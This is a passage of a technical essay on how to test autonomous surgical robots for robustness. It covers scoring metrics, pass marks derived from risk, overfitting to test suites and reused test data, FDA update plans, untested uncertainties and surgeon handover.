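It is also unclear which movements matter in surgery. Higham and colleagues measure jerk partly because abrupt movement stresses and wears a robot arm. Nagy and Haidegger rate jerk as a questionable measure for surgical robots because it has mainly been used to judge human surgeons' motor skills. They rate the force on tissue much more highly, because too much causes damage and too little leaves a knot loose. Force seems the better choice for a device that touches patients, but researchers rarely measure it because sensors are hard to fit on very small instruments that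 need sterilising.

If the needle robot picks up the needle in 95 of 100 trials but presses too hard on the tissue in eight of those 95, its success rate is 95% and its rate of acceptable pickups is 87%. Neither figure counts near misses, such as a gripper passing half a millimetre from an artery, so testers would also have to record the closest approach to anything the robot should avoid.

Some of these measurements also need better test material. Wang, Yang and colleagues counted a trial as a success once the robot had grasped the thread. They could not properly assess how gently the robot then pulled, because the silicone they used does not stretch or tear like tissue.

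### Comparing movements when there is no single right answer

There are many good ways to reach for a needle, so testers can't mark a path as right or wrong by comparing it with a model answer. *Metamorphic testing* avoids the problem by running the device twice and checking whether the two results are related as they should be. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested five such relations on simulated robots:

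- If testers replace the verb in the command with a synonym, the path should stay almost the same.
- It should also stay almost the same if they add an object well away from the target.
- A small change in the brightness of the light should make little difference either.
- If they turn "pick the apple" into "don't pick the apple", the path should change.
- If they move the target, the path should shift by a similar distance.

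They measured the difference between two paths with the *Fréchet distance*. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, both free to vary their speed but not to turn back. The distance is the shortest lead that would let them both finish. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two paths and $\delta$ is the tolerance, the first three relations require $d_F(\tau_1,\tau_2)\le\delta$. When the target moves by a distance $\lVert\Delta p\rVert$, the requirement becomes

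$$\alpha\lVert\Delta p\rVert\le d_F(\tau_1,\tau_2)\le\beta\lVert\Delta p\rVert$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how closely the robot's path has to follow the move.

Valle and colleagues took 1,864 trials in which the robot had completed the task and made five altered versions of each. With a tolerance of 20 cm, they found 6,286 failures among the 9,320 pairs of original and altered trials. The ordinary success check and the path comparison both flagged 2,519 of these, the success check alone flagged 1,776, and the path comparison alone flagged 1,991. Two experts examined a sample and found that the path comparison often caught detours, unsteady movement and collisions, while the success check mostly caught unfinished tasks.

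The 1,991 violations may include safe movements, because a robot that takes a different but equally safe route also breaks the relation. Valle and colleagues chose their three tolerances, 10, 20 and 30 cm, from the spread of distances in preliminary results, with 20 cm near the middle, so a large number of violations at 20 cm was to be expected. At 30 cm, the path comparison alone accounted for only 17% of the failures.

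For the needle robot, all three tolerances are far too loose. Testers could set a tighter one by repeating the same trial many times, measuring how much the path varies, and adding a margin based on the distance to the nearest delicate tissue.

### Where the pass mark comes from

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, estimate the risks, compare them with criteria set in advance, and reduce those that are too high. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk.

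An invented example shows how a manufacturer might get from a risk to a number of trials. Suppose the robot picks up a needle 20 times in an operation, and one failed pickup in ten scratches an organ. Clinicians advising the manufacturer judge that such a scratch is acceptable in at most one operation in 500. The highest acceptable failure rate, $f$, is then

$$f=\frac{1/500}{20\times0.1}=0.001$$

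or 0.1%, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

The same reasoning sets the weight of each perturbation. If heavy smoke is present during 2% of pickups and the robot fails in 2% of those, smoke contributes 0.04 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which leaves 0.06 for everything else. A robot can therefore fail fairly often in a rare condition and still be acceptable, if failures there are no more harmful than elsewhere.

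The manufacturer sets the acceptance criterion, and the regulator or notified body decides whether the reasoning behind it is good enough. The people who write a suite are poorly placed to set the criterion, because the same robot might need a much stricter limit beside an artery than on a training pad. Nagy and Haidegger argue that manufacturers will have to show that an autonomous system performs at least as well as a human surgeon. To use that as the pass mark, somebody would first have to measure surgeons on the same task under the same perturbations. Wang, Yang and colleagues had no human baseline for following a suture, even under ideal conditions.

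Supervision can greatly change how many trials a pass needs. If the surgeon in the invented example stopped nine out of ten harmful failures in time, the acceptable failure rate would rise to 1% and the number of trials would fall to 299. The manufacturer would then have to test whether surgeons can react that quickly when the robot fails unexpectedly.

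## What happens when the same suite is used for years?

A fixed suite gradually becomes a worse measure of robustness. Developers train their devices on the perturbations it lists, so scores can rise even if the devices handle nothing else any better. Repeated testing also leaks information about the test data through the scores, even when developers never see the data. Statistical safeguards slow this leakage but require more test data. Maintainers therefore have to keep revising the suite, which makes old and new results harder to compare.

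### Training on the listed perturbations

Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) describe the harmful form of this problem in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. A specification is a measurable stand-in for a general requirement. For example, a score on blurred images can stand in for robustness. *Specification overfitting* occurs when developers improve the score on one specification but make the system worse at its main task or on other specifications.

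Suppose the needle robot fails in 4% of pickups during real operations. Disturbances on the suite's list account for 3 percentage points and other conditions for 1. Training that halves the listed failures lowers the total to 2.5% if the unlisted failures stay the same. If the training also triples the unlisted failures, the total rises to 4.5%, even though the robot's score on the suite improves by the same amount in both cases.

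The first outcome is the main reply to complaints about teaching to the test. An ECG detector that copes with electrode noise because its developers trained it on electrode noise is still a better detector. This reply is convincing when the suite covers the hazards patients most often face and somebody has checked that performance has not worsened elsewhere.

Researchers often skip that check. Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 widely cited AI papers that measured a specification such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them the researchers tried to improve the score, but only 48 examined the effect on other measures, and 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the score.

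### Does the training carry over?

SegSTRONG-C, a competition in which models mark surgical instruments in disturbed images, provides some evidence. Ding and colleagues trained two networks with digital imitations of smoke, blood and low light, but did not imitate the fourth disturbance, a change in the tissue behind the instruments. The table shows how much training with the imitations raised the Dice score under all four disturbances.

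| Test condition | Imitated in training? | UNet++ | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Yes | +0.076 | +0.081 |
| Low light | Yes | +0.067 | +0.066 |
| Bleeding | Yes | +0.003 | +0.090 |
| Changed tissue | No | +0.001 | +0.018 |

The changed tissue had reduced both networks' performance only slightly. Mask2Former recovered about half of that drop, while UNet++ recovered almost none of it.

Other results from the competition suggest that gains carry over more between disturbances. Adding real smoky images to the training set also improved scores with blood and in low light. A standard mix of image changes, which its designers had tuned on everyday photographs, helped under every disturbance. Without it, UNet++'s score on changed tissue fell from 0.946 to 0.823.

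Ding and colleagues nevertheless do not assume that the winners' methods are robust to other disturbances, because both winning teams had tailored their methods to the disturbances they knew about. The organisers released the hidden test images in October 2024, so a high score from a later model is weaker evidence of robustness than a high score from the competition.

Results from simulations of general-purpose robots are just as mixed. Extra training on the LIBERO-Plus perturbations helped one model cope with a turned camera but barely helped it cope with hardware faults, whereas Guo and colleagues' training method improved π0 under a movement bias it had not been trained on.

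Since carry-over is hard to predict, testers should measure it. *Systematic benchmarking of omics computational tools*, a review of software for biological data, suggests publishing some benchmark data for training and reserving the rest for tests. The maintainers of a robustness suite could likewise publish some entire types of perturbation and reserve others. If older devices did equally well on both sets, but a new device retains 85% of its clean performance on the published perturbations and 50% on the reserved ones, its developers have probably trained it to handle the published ones specifically.

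### How scores reveal a hidden test set

Developers can overfit to a test set even when its data are kept secret. If they see a score after each attempt, they will keep the changes that raised it and drop the others. Some of those changes raised the score only because they happened to suit the particular cases in the test set, and over many rounds these chance gains accumulate.

Suppose a hidden set contains 100 X-rays and the pass mark is 87 correct answers. A manufacturer has 20 versions of an X-ray reader, each with a true accuracy of 80%. A single version has about a 4.7% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

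$$1-(1-0.047)^{20}\approx0.62$$

With 50 versions, the chance rises to 91%. The manufacturer could submit the best-scoring version with an apparent accuracy of 87% or more, but it would still average 80% on new X-rays. The real chance would be lower because versions of one model tend to fail on the same cases, but the bias would still favour whoever submits most often.

A developer who uses each result to design the next version can do more damage. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Several of them work at the FDA, though the paper does not represent the agency's official view. They started with the best possible model, so none of the 50 changes they tested could improve it. The test set had 100 cases, and the simulated developer learned only whether each change had passed an ordinary significance test.

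The developer adjusted irrelevant variables and, whenever a change passed the test, made further changes in the same direction. In 75% of runs, at least one inferior version passed. Feng and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. By the end, AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

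This developer was trying to exploit the test, and real developers may do less harm. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, a radiology paper, cites a study of competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their scores repeatedly on one hidden set before a final ranking on another, yet the study found little sign of serious overfitting. But medical test sets are often small, so chance affects scores more. The paper still favours limiting the number of runs and choosing cases at random each time.

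Manufacturers have good reasons to reuse data. Alexej Gossmann, an FDA scientist, told Diagnostics World News (2019) that medical data with reliable correct answers are scarce and that collecting more may be unethical. Physical robot trials become less informative more slowly with reuse because no two are identical. But a simulated suite with fixed starting scenes, or a fixed list of reworded commands, can lose its value as a test just as a reused set of X-rays does.

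### Answers protected by noise

Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, examined the problem and a possible solution. The method that Gossmann and other FDA scientists have studied, called *Thresholdout*, limits what each answer reveals:

1. The developer submits a model and its score on the training data.
2. An evaluator, which can be a program, runs the model on the hidden data and compares the two scores.
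3. If the scores are close, the evaluator returns the training score, which the developer already knew.
4. If they are far apart, the evaluator returns the hidden score with random noise added, and counts this answer against a fixed allowance.

The evaluator also adds noise to the cut-off between "close" and "far apart", so that the developer can't work out the hidden score by submitting models that fall near the cut-off. When the allowance runs out, the evaluator needs new data.

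In a set of 100 cases, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 1 percentage point. If the noise is typically 2 points, the developer can't tell whether a 1-point rise is real, and so learns little about any single case.

The noise also makes the score less precise. With 100 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces a typical error of 4 points. Adding noise of 2 points raises this to $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}\approx4.5$. The evaluator would need about 133 cases, a third more, to bring it back to 4.

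Feng and colleagues report that methods with a mathematical guarantee covering many rounds need test sets too large for many fields, or very large amounts of noise. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment on this trade-off, in which researchers repeatedly retrained and tested five types of learning algorithm on the same small dataset. Ordinary reuse substantially inflated the measured AUC. Thresholdout reduced the inflation but made the estimates less certain.

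### Answers limited to yes or no

Feng and colleagues prefer to tell the developer only whether an update has passed. In their simulation, this wasn't enough when each test used an ordinary threshold, so they also limit the chance of ever approving a bad update.

A simple way to keep the total error within a limit is to divide the permitted error among all the tests that could occur. The developer's next update can depend on each yes-or-no result, so a sequence of 15 updates has $2^{15}-1=32{,}767$ possible tests. If the total permitted error is 10%, each test is allowed an error probability of about 3 in a million. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting the same improvement with 80% probability then takes about six times as many cases as a single test at 10%.

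Feng and colleagues reduce this drawback in three ways. When an update passes, they reassign its share of the permitted error to later tests. They also account for how similar successive versions are. Finally, the developer can specify in advance exactly how the model would be updated, which makes it easier to approve real updates that stay close to the plan.

In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, most of them beneficial, equal division led to two approved updates on average. Passing on the unused error raised this to 4.5, and the version with an advance plan raised it to 5.5. The developer gets less detail in return for this protection, since a bare "no" doesn't show whether the needle robot failed because of smoke or delayed movements.

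### Maintaining the list and the data

The FDA has published practical advice on reusing test data in its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images, revised in 2022. The guidance does not cover software used during operations. It discourages reuse, but recommends these controls for manufacturers who want to reuse their own data:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time.
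- Retire images from equipment or procedures that no longer represent current practice.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how often each case can be used.
- Keep developers away from the data and give them only summary results.
- Record who used the data, when, and with what result.

The manufacturer should also report performance separately on reused and new cases. A much better result on the reused ones would suggest that the software had become tuned to them.

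When many manufacturers share a suite, its custodian must also decide whether to publish the tests or keep them secret. As with the insulin simulator, secrecy protects a test from exploitation but also hides its mistakes. A mixture seems best for the needle robot. The custodian could publish the perturbations, severity levels and scoring code but withhold the scenes and spoken commands, as China's national laboratory does with its retinal photographs. This would slow the leak of test data, but developers could still train on the published kinds of perturbation.

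Every change to the list, data or scoring should produce a new version number, which should appear beside every score. Suppose the needle robot scores 92% on version 1 and 85% on version 2, and an updated robot scores 88% on version 2. The new test is harder and the update is an improvement, but comparing only the 92% and the 88% would make the update look worse. Custodians therefore need to run some unchanged devices on both versions.

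The suite's maintainers should be slow to retire a test just because every device passes it. LIBERO-Plus removed cases that most models solved, which makes sense for comparing models, but in a safety suite an easy test may still catch an update that has broken something. A better reason to retire a test is that the hazard has disappeared, for example because hospitals have replaced the type of endoscope the test represents.

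Incidents should prompt new tests, but copying an incident exactly can be unfair to the device involved. The FDA guidance allows manufacturers to include extra difficult cases, but not to choose them by how the device performed on them. If one company's robot drops a needle in a patch of glare, adding that exact scene would penalise a robot already known to fail there. The custodian should instead add a range of glare conditions and test every robot on them.

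The hardest choice is whether to retest devices approved under an older version of the suite. Retesting all of them after each revision would be expensive, since each condition can take hundreds of trials, but never retesting them would leave a known hazard unchecked in devices that hospitals still use. A reasonable rule would be to retest promptly when a new item was added because of a serious injury, and otherwise at the device's next significant update.

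### Updating a device under an agreed plan

A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in a submission to the FDA, describing future changes to its AI and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans for AI software in March 2023 and a final version in December 2024.

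The plan can conflict with a revised suite. Suppose the FDA authorises a plan under which each update to the needle robot must pass version 1. Two years later, the custodian adds a test for slack cables in version 2. If the plan specifies version 1, the manufacturer can keep releasing updates that have not been through the new test. If it specifies "the current version", the custodian can change the conditions of an authorisation without the FDA reviewing the new pass mark.

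One compromise would be to keep version 1 as the agreed criterion and require the manufacturer to run version 2 as well. A failure on a new item would stop further updates until the FDA had looked at the failure. The FDA lists related questions as unresolved, including what to do when the correct answers in a test set change, and how much a device may change before its benefits and risks need reconsidering.

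Frequent updates also make hidden test data less useful, because the same data are reused each time. A device updated every month would be tested on the same data 60 times in five years. Feng and colleagues' advance plan could help, and a change control plan might serve as that plan if it specified the training data and methods in enough detail.

It also matters which version each update is compared with. If each update may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the previous version, five updates could take a robot from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the original prevents this decline. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes FDA-supported work on two updating procedures which guarantee that the updated model is worse than the original by no more than a set margin. Both did better than the unchanged model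 in simulations and in predicting the risk of chronic lung disease.

An updated model can also lose abilities that the latest tests don't check. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper from an FDA-supported project, proposes measuring how an updated model performs on earlier datasets. This measure, called "retention", is different from the retention ratio used for perturbations. A low value may be a concern if the earlier data still represent some of the device's patients. This is also a reason to run old versions of a suite alongside the new one.

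Retraining an algorithm on new data or altering its parameters may make it "modified" under FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers radiology software.

### Who should run the suite?

| Custodian | Main advantage | Incentive to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can require tests and receives reports of injuries | May hesitate to adopt a test that casts doubt on its own past approvals |
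| Standards body | Brings together engineers, clinicians and manufacturers | Members from industry may favour tests their products already pass |
| Notified body | Already examines devices for the EU market | Manufacturers choose and pay it, so strictness may cost it clients |
| Independent laboratory | Can keep data secret and specialise in testing | Earns more from repeated attempts if it charges for each one |

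The standards bodies deserve particular scrutiny in Europe because the AI Act gives legal weight to officially recognised standards. Compliance with them can also make it harder for an injured person to win a claim. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that every requirement has an accurate measure and that changing a system to meet the measure will not harm it in other ways. They question whether leaving such decisions to standards bodies sufficiently protects the people affected.

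Dividing the work would weaken some of these incentives. A standards body could publish the list, with enough votes held by clinicians and patients to keep manufacturers from controlling it. An independent laboratory could hold the hidden scenes and commands, charge the same fee whatever the result, and limit each company's attempts. The regulator would set or review the pass mark and send the other two enough detail from incident reports to write new tests.

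## Which kinds of uncertainty does a fixed suite leave untested?

Even a well-maintained suite tests only the disturbances somebody has listed, usually one at a time and often for less than a minute. It leaves out most unusual patients, damage the robot causes, faults that develop over hours, and surgeons who have to take over without warning. Testers could close some of these gaps by lengthening the list, but others need a different kind of test. Some problems will appear only after hospitals start using the device.

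### Chance, lack of knowledge and missing events

Suppose the needle robot succeeds in 45 of 50 trials in light smoke. Nobody can tell whether the next trial will succeed, because the outcome depends on small random differences. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, or chance variation. The testers also don't know the robot's true success rate, which could be as low as 80%. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, and more trials would reduce it. The robot may also meet something missing from the test plan, such as mesh from an old hernia repair. This is *ontological* uncertainty, where the testers' model of the world lacks something relevant.

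*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference between chance and lack of knowledge with two guesses. One person guesses the result of a coin toss, and another guesses whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Both may be equally unsure, but only the second person could find the answer in a dictionary.

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), a paper about self-driving cars, Gansch and Adee add ontological uncertainty. Their example is a universe with two planets. An observer who has recorded the planets' past positions can give only probabilities for where one of them is now, and each new observation makes those probabilities more accurate. Then a third planet pulls the other two off course. No refinement of the two-planet model would have predicted this, so the observer has to notice the surprise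 and build a new model.

Gansch and Adee separate the three kinds of uncertainty because they need different remedies. Overlapping sensors, or components that report their own uncertainty, can help with known weaknesses. These measures can hardly help with what the designers left out altogether, so there Gansch and Adee prefer monitoring the product in use and updating it. Manufacturers can also avoid some surprises by restricting where a product operates.

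The borders between these kinds of uncertainty depend on what testers measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two groups of cases can overlap on one measurement and separate completely when a second is added. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise describes the border between chance and lack of knowledge as a modelling choice. Suppose the needle slips out of the gripper in one trial out of ten. A tester who records only the smoke level will treat this as chance, while one who also records moisture might find that the needle slips whenever the gripper is wet. Some failures that look random in a suite's results may therefore have causes that nobody recorded.

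### What repeated noise can measure

Most of the noise in a suite is chance variation at a strength the testers chose. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues add random errors of a set typical size to the gripper's reported position. Repeated trials show how often a policy succeeds with errors of that size, which also reduces the testers' lack of knowledge about that setting.

Other listed items, such as an unfamiliar camera angle or phrase, test for gaps in what a policy has learned. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) classifies such gaps as lack of knowledge and gives the example of a network trained only on outdoor scenes that has to interpret a room. But a fixed suite can include only the angles and phrases that testers thought of.

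A short calculation shows how much the unlisted conditions can matter. Let $u$ be the share of real pickups that take place in conditions missing from the list. If the robot fails at a rate $F_L$ in listed conditions and $F_U$ in unlisted ones, its overall failure rate is

$$F=(1-u)F_L+u\,F_U$$

The suite measures only $F_L$. Suppose $F_L$ is 0.1% and 2% of pickups take place in unlisted conditions. Since $F_U$, the rate in those conditions, could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate is between about 0.1% and 2.1%. Running ten times as many trials would hardly narrow this range.

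In the earlier example of a pass mark, the manufacturer could accept a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If one pickup in 500 took place in an unlisted condition and the robot failed in half of those, these failures alone would reach that limit. The suite can't measure $u$ either. A manufacturer could estimate part of it by checking recordings of operations against the list, but only if the recordings included the relevant hospitals and patients.

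### What health researchers test

Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, examined what researchers mean when they call a medical model robust. They included 274 studies of models that support decisions such as diagnosis and treatment. From these they extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept, and they sorted the concepts into eight groups:

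- altered or noisy inputs
- missing data
- errors in the labels used for training
- imbalanced data, with too few examples of one outcome
- the choice of features that the model uses
- the choice and training of the model
- data from other populations, equipment or care settings
- adversarial attacks

Altered inputs were the most common concept, with 142 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least common, with 15 (3%). Researchers therefore paid most attention to the disturbances that are easiest to list, and least to whether a model performs well on outcomes that are rare in its training data, which is closer to the problem of unusual patients.

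These percentages may exaggerate the difference. Balendran and colleagues searched mainly for the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", which probably favoured studies of altered inputs. Researchers who study rare patients may describe their work as research on fairness or generalisation instead. The search also ended in March 2023, before most work on large general-purpose medical models. A further check in October 2024 found only two eligible studies of such models.

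The review covers models that give advice, so none of the eight groups includes a clinician taking over from a device, or a device whose actions change its own next input. The medical literature on robustness is therefore of little help with the gaps that matter most for a surgical robot.

### Unusual patients

Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) argue in *At the cutting edge* that surgery is less predictable than driving. Anatomy varies naturally, earlier procedures alter it further, and surgeons sometimes find something during an operation that changes its purpose. A policy trained on typical cases may have learned where a structure usually lies instead of how to recognise it.

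Experiments on gallbladder removal offer some evidence. In this operation, a surgeon uses clips to close two small tubes, the cystic artery and the bile-carrying cystic duct, and then cuts them. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the makers of LIBERO-MOR, trained three policies to do the cutting with a da Vinci research robot. Three clips were already on the target tube, and the robot had to cut it within 40 seconds without harming other tissue.

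The researchers trained one version of each policy on 700 demonstrations with a gallbladder phantom, an artificial model of the organ. They trained another version on the same demonstrations plus 700 clips from surgical videos, for which they had estimated the movements of the instrument. They then ran 20 trials of each version in three settings:

| Policy | Training | Phantom | Normal tissue | Abnormal tissue |
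|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Phantom only | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| ACT | Phantom and video | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| π0 | Phantom only | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| π0 | Phantom and video | 65% | 35% | 20% |
| Gr00t-H | Phantom only | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Gr00t-H | Phantom and video | 70% | 55% | 50% |

In the abnormal setting, the duct and artery had either swapped places or not been fully separated from the surrounding tissue. All three policies trained with video did worse there, with a combined 24 successes in 60 trials, compared with 32 in 60 on normal tissue. This difference could be due to chance.

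The change from phantom to real tissue had a much larger effect. Policies trained only on the phantom succeeded in 70% of phantom trials and about 12% of trials on normal tissue. They did no worse on abnormal tissue, but only because they already failed so often on normal tissue. Testers can't learn much about how unusual anatomy affects a robot until it is competent on ordinary anatomy.

Extra training on a phantom may even make the problem worse. In the same study, the researchers doubled the number of suture-pad demonstrations used to train three needle-picking policies. Average success on the pad rose from 80% to 83%, while success on pig liver and gallbladder fell from 18% to 8% (from 11 to 5 successes in 60 trials). That drop may also be due to chance, but anyone who tested only on the pad would have concluded that the extra training helped.

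The "abnormal" setting in these tests mainly tested an unfamiliar layout, because the normal tissue had the duct on the left of the picture, as in the training videos. It did not represent inflammation, scars from earlier surgery or a tumour. The tissue was also outside a living body, so it could not bleed or move with breathing. The success rates don't show how the robot failed. The researchers report that policies trained only on the phantom sometimes approached the wrong tube, which would be far more dangerous in a patient than running out of time.

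A longer list could include known variants, such as a swapped duct and artery, since testers can build them into phantoms or arrange real tissue to match. Rare variants are harder because developers may never see them. If a variant occurs in one patient in 200, a collection of 300 recorded operations has a 22% chance of containing no example:

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{300}\approx0.22$$

The collection would need 598 operations to have a 95% chance of including even one case, and one case is not enough to measure a success rate. Scar tissue is even harder, because it differs from patient to patient and there may be no short set of variants to copy.

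### Tissue that the robot changes

Testers normally set a perturbation in advance, and it stays the same whatever the robot does. Lin and colleagues, for example, partly covered the needle in blood before the robot started to move. In an operation, the robot might cause the bleeding itself. The blood would then obscure the camera's view, making the next movement less accurate and further damage more likely.

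Two robots can therefore get the same scores on a suite but perform very differently in surgery. Suppose both pick up the needle 90% of the time when the view is clear and 55% of the time when blood obscures it. Robot C nicks a vessel in 1% of its pickups and robot D in 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an operation includes 20 pickups and that any bleeding obscures the view for the rest of the operation.

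| | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|
| Suite score, clear view | 90% | 90% |
| Suite score, blood in view | 55% | 55% |
| Average pickups with a clear view | 18.2 | 8.8 |
| Average pickups in blood | 1.8 | 11.2 |
| Success over the whole operation | 87% | 70% |

The suite measures how each robot copes with blood but not how often it causes bleeding. Testers could record every contact with a vessel, which would help tell the robots apart. Predicting what happens after a contact would also require tissue that bleeds and deforms realistically.

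Most simulators for general-purpose robots don't model soft tissue. *Colosseum V2* acknowledges that its simulator handles only rigid objects and doesn't capture the full complexity of friction and contact. It compares the simulator with a real arm on five tasks and finds that the relative effect of each perturbation differed between the two by 12.3 percentage points on average, which is a fairly good match. But this result supports the simulator only for the kinds of rigid household objects used in the comparison, so it offers little assurance about a needle lying on a liver.

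Nagy and Haidegger rank test environments for surgical robots on a five-step scale. It runs from abstract training boards to realistic or living tissues that have all the movements of a living body and that the robot cuts or otherwise divides. They expect benchmarks to become considerably harder to build towards the realistic end. They also report that the most studied training exercise for automation is moving small objects between pegs, probably because it is simple.

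Cutting is especially hard to test because each cut permanently changes the tissue for later trials, whereas a robot that drops a needle can try again. The SurgVIL researchers also stopped a trial whenever the robot seemed likely to damage tissue. This was sensible for their purpose, but it left untested how the robot responds to damage it has caused.

Some testing on living tissue is possible. Khanna and colleagues describe STAR, a suturing robot that has joined sections of intestine in live pigs, with results comparable to manual keyhole surgery. It tracks the tissue with near-infrared markers, times its movements to the animal's breathing and measures the tension in the thread. But animals differ, so testers can't repeat exactly the same disturbance for every device. Adding "bleeding" to a list of perturbations would cover blood already present when the robot starts, but bleeding that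 depends on the robot's own movements needs a different method.

### Disturbances that arrive together

LIBERO-MOR applies only one perturbation per trial. In an operation, smoke, a moving organ and a badly calibrated camera may all be present at once.

Two disturbances can be worse together because each removes the robot's protection against the other. If blood hides the gripper from the camera, the robot may rely on its position readings, and if those readings are slightly wrong, the camera can correct them. When both problems occur at once, the robot has nothing accurate to steer by. One disturbance can also magnify another. A delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters while the needle lies still, but if breathing moves the tissue at 10 mm a second, the gripper arrives 2 mm from its target, about twice the width of a surgical needle.

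If the effects were independent, the retention ratios would roughly multiply:

$$r_{AB}\approx r_A\times r_B$$

Tests of single perturbations can't show whether two disturbances make each other worse. Hiding part of the image left the LIBERO-MOR models with an average of 32.7% of their clean performance, and noise in the gripper's reported position left them with 39.1%. Multiplying these gives about 13%, so a measured result well below that with both present would suggest that each disturbance worsens the other's effect.

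The published evidence on combined changes comes from simulations of general-purpose robots. In *The Colosseum*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 20 tasks with 14 kinds of change to the scene, including colours, lighting, friction and camera position. The changes reduced success rates by 30% to 50% when applied separately and by more than 75% together. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that existing tests of robot models don't adequately capture complex distribution shifts.

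The successor, Colosseum V2, describes its "All" condition as applying every perturbation simultaneously. The condition changes the colour, texture and size of objects, the lighting, the camera position, the starting positions and the command, and adds extra objects to the scene. The description can't be quite literal, because two of the four command perturbations, deleting the command and replacing it with random words, exclude each other.

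A condition that combines several changes adds only one item to the list, and passing it is useful evidence about a robot. But if the robot fails, testers can't tell which combination was responsible, and some changes may hide the effects of others. The developers found, for instance, that enlarging an object often made a task easier, because a bigger banana is easier to scoop up. π0.5 also averaged only 12.6% on the two-armed tasks without any changes, so no combination could have lowered its success rate by much.

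Testing combinations systematically soon becomes impractical. With 22 perturbations, the number of pairs is

$$\binom{22}{2}=\frac{22\times21}{2}=231$$

Each perturbation has three severity levels, so each pair has nine settings. With 40 tasks and five repeats, as in LIBERO-MOR, the totals for one model are:

| Perturbations in each trial | Combinations | Settings | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22 | 66 | 13,200 |
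| Two | 231 | 2,079 | 415,800 |
| Three | 1,540 | 41,580 | 8,316,000 |

At two minutes per trial, testing every pair of disturbances on one physical robot would take about 19 months without a break, and testing every group of three would take more than 31 years. Simulators are much faster, but they are useful only for disturbances they reproduce well.

Testers don't need to test every pair of conditions. They could use a risk analysis to identify pairs that are likely to occur in surgery, such as smoke with bleeding or delay with moving tissue. Testing 20 such pairs, each at one severity setting, would take 4,000 trials on the same tasks. A longer list can cover the most likely pairs, but it can't rule out a harmful combination that nobody suspected.

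### Hours instead of seconds

LIBERO-MOR ends each trial after at most 220 steps, which is about 15 seconds for a robot that makes 15 movements a second. An operation can last for hours, which allows several kinds of failure that short trials miss.

A fixed suite can miss slow drift. Suppose a robot's calibration shifts by 0.5 mm an hour as its motors warm up, so that after four hours the gripper is 2 mm off target. A laboratory that recalibrates the robot every morning and runs short trials might see errors of only a fraction of a millimetre. Engineers can add the drift to the suite by starting trials with offsets of 1, 2 and 3 mm, but only after running the robot long enough to discover how it drifts. They would also have to check whether the device detects and corrects the error.

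Intermittent faults are easier to miss. A loose cable, for example, might interrupt the camera signal about once every three hours. Two hundred 15-second trials total only 50 minutes of operation, so they have about a 24% chance of including at least one interruption. Testers who suspect the problem can interrupt the signal deliberately. LIBERO-MOR includes a similar test with dropped commands, in which the models kept an average of 70% of their clean performance. But its settings represent brief interruptions within a short task, so they don't show what happens if the camera fails for three seconds while the gripper is pulling on tissue.

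Each stage of an operation also changes the scene for the next. In gallbladder removal, the surgeon exposes the tubes, clips them, cuts them and then frees the organ. The SurgVIL robot started with the clips already in place, so it never had to deal with a badly placed clip or work out whether the clipping was finished. The researchers state that their results do not establish performance over long procedures.

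An error in one stage can also create unfamiliar conditions for a later stage. A clip placed 2 mm too far along the duct may count as a success when testers score clipping alone, but it leaves less room for the scissors. A suite can include the misplaced clip as another starting condition, but testers would have to run the stages in sequence to find out how often the robot creates that condition itself.

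### The people around the robot

A surgeon who supervises the robot has to take over when it fails. Nagy and Haidegger divide the robot's part in a handover into recognising the problem, asking for help as early as possible and giving up control safely. The surgeon has to notice the request, understand the situation and act. The handover prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

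where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time between the start of the problem and the injury. A robotics suite may measure the first term, but it can't measure the other human delays without a surgeon in the test. Nagy and Haidegger found that researchers who automate surgical tasks rarely assess handover.

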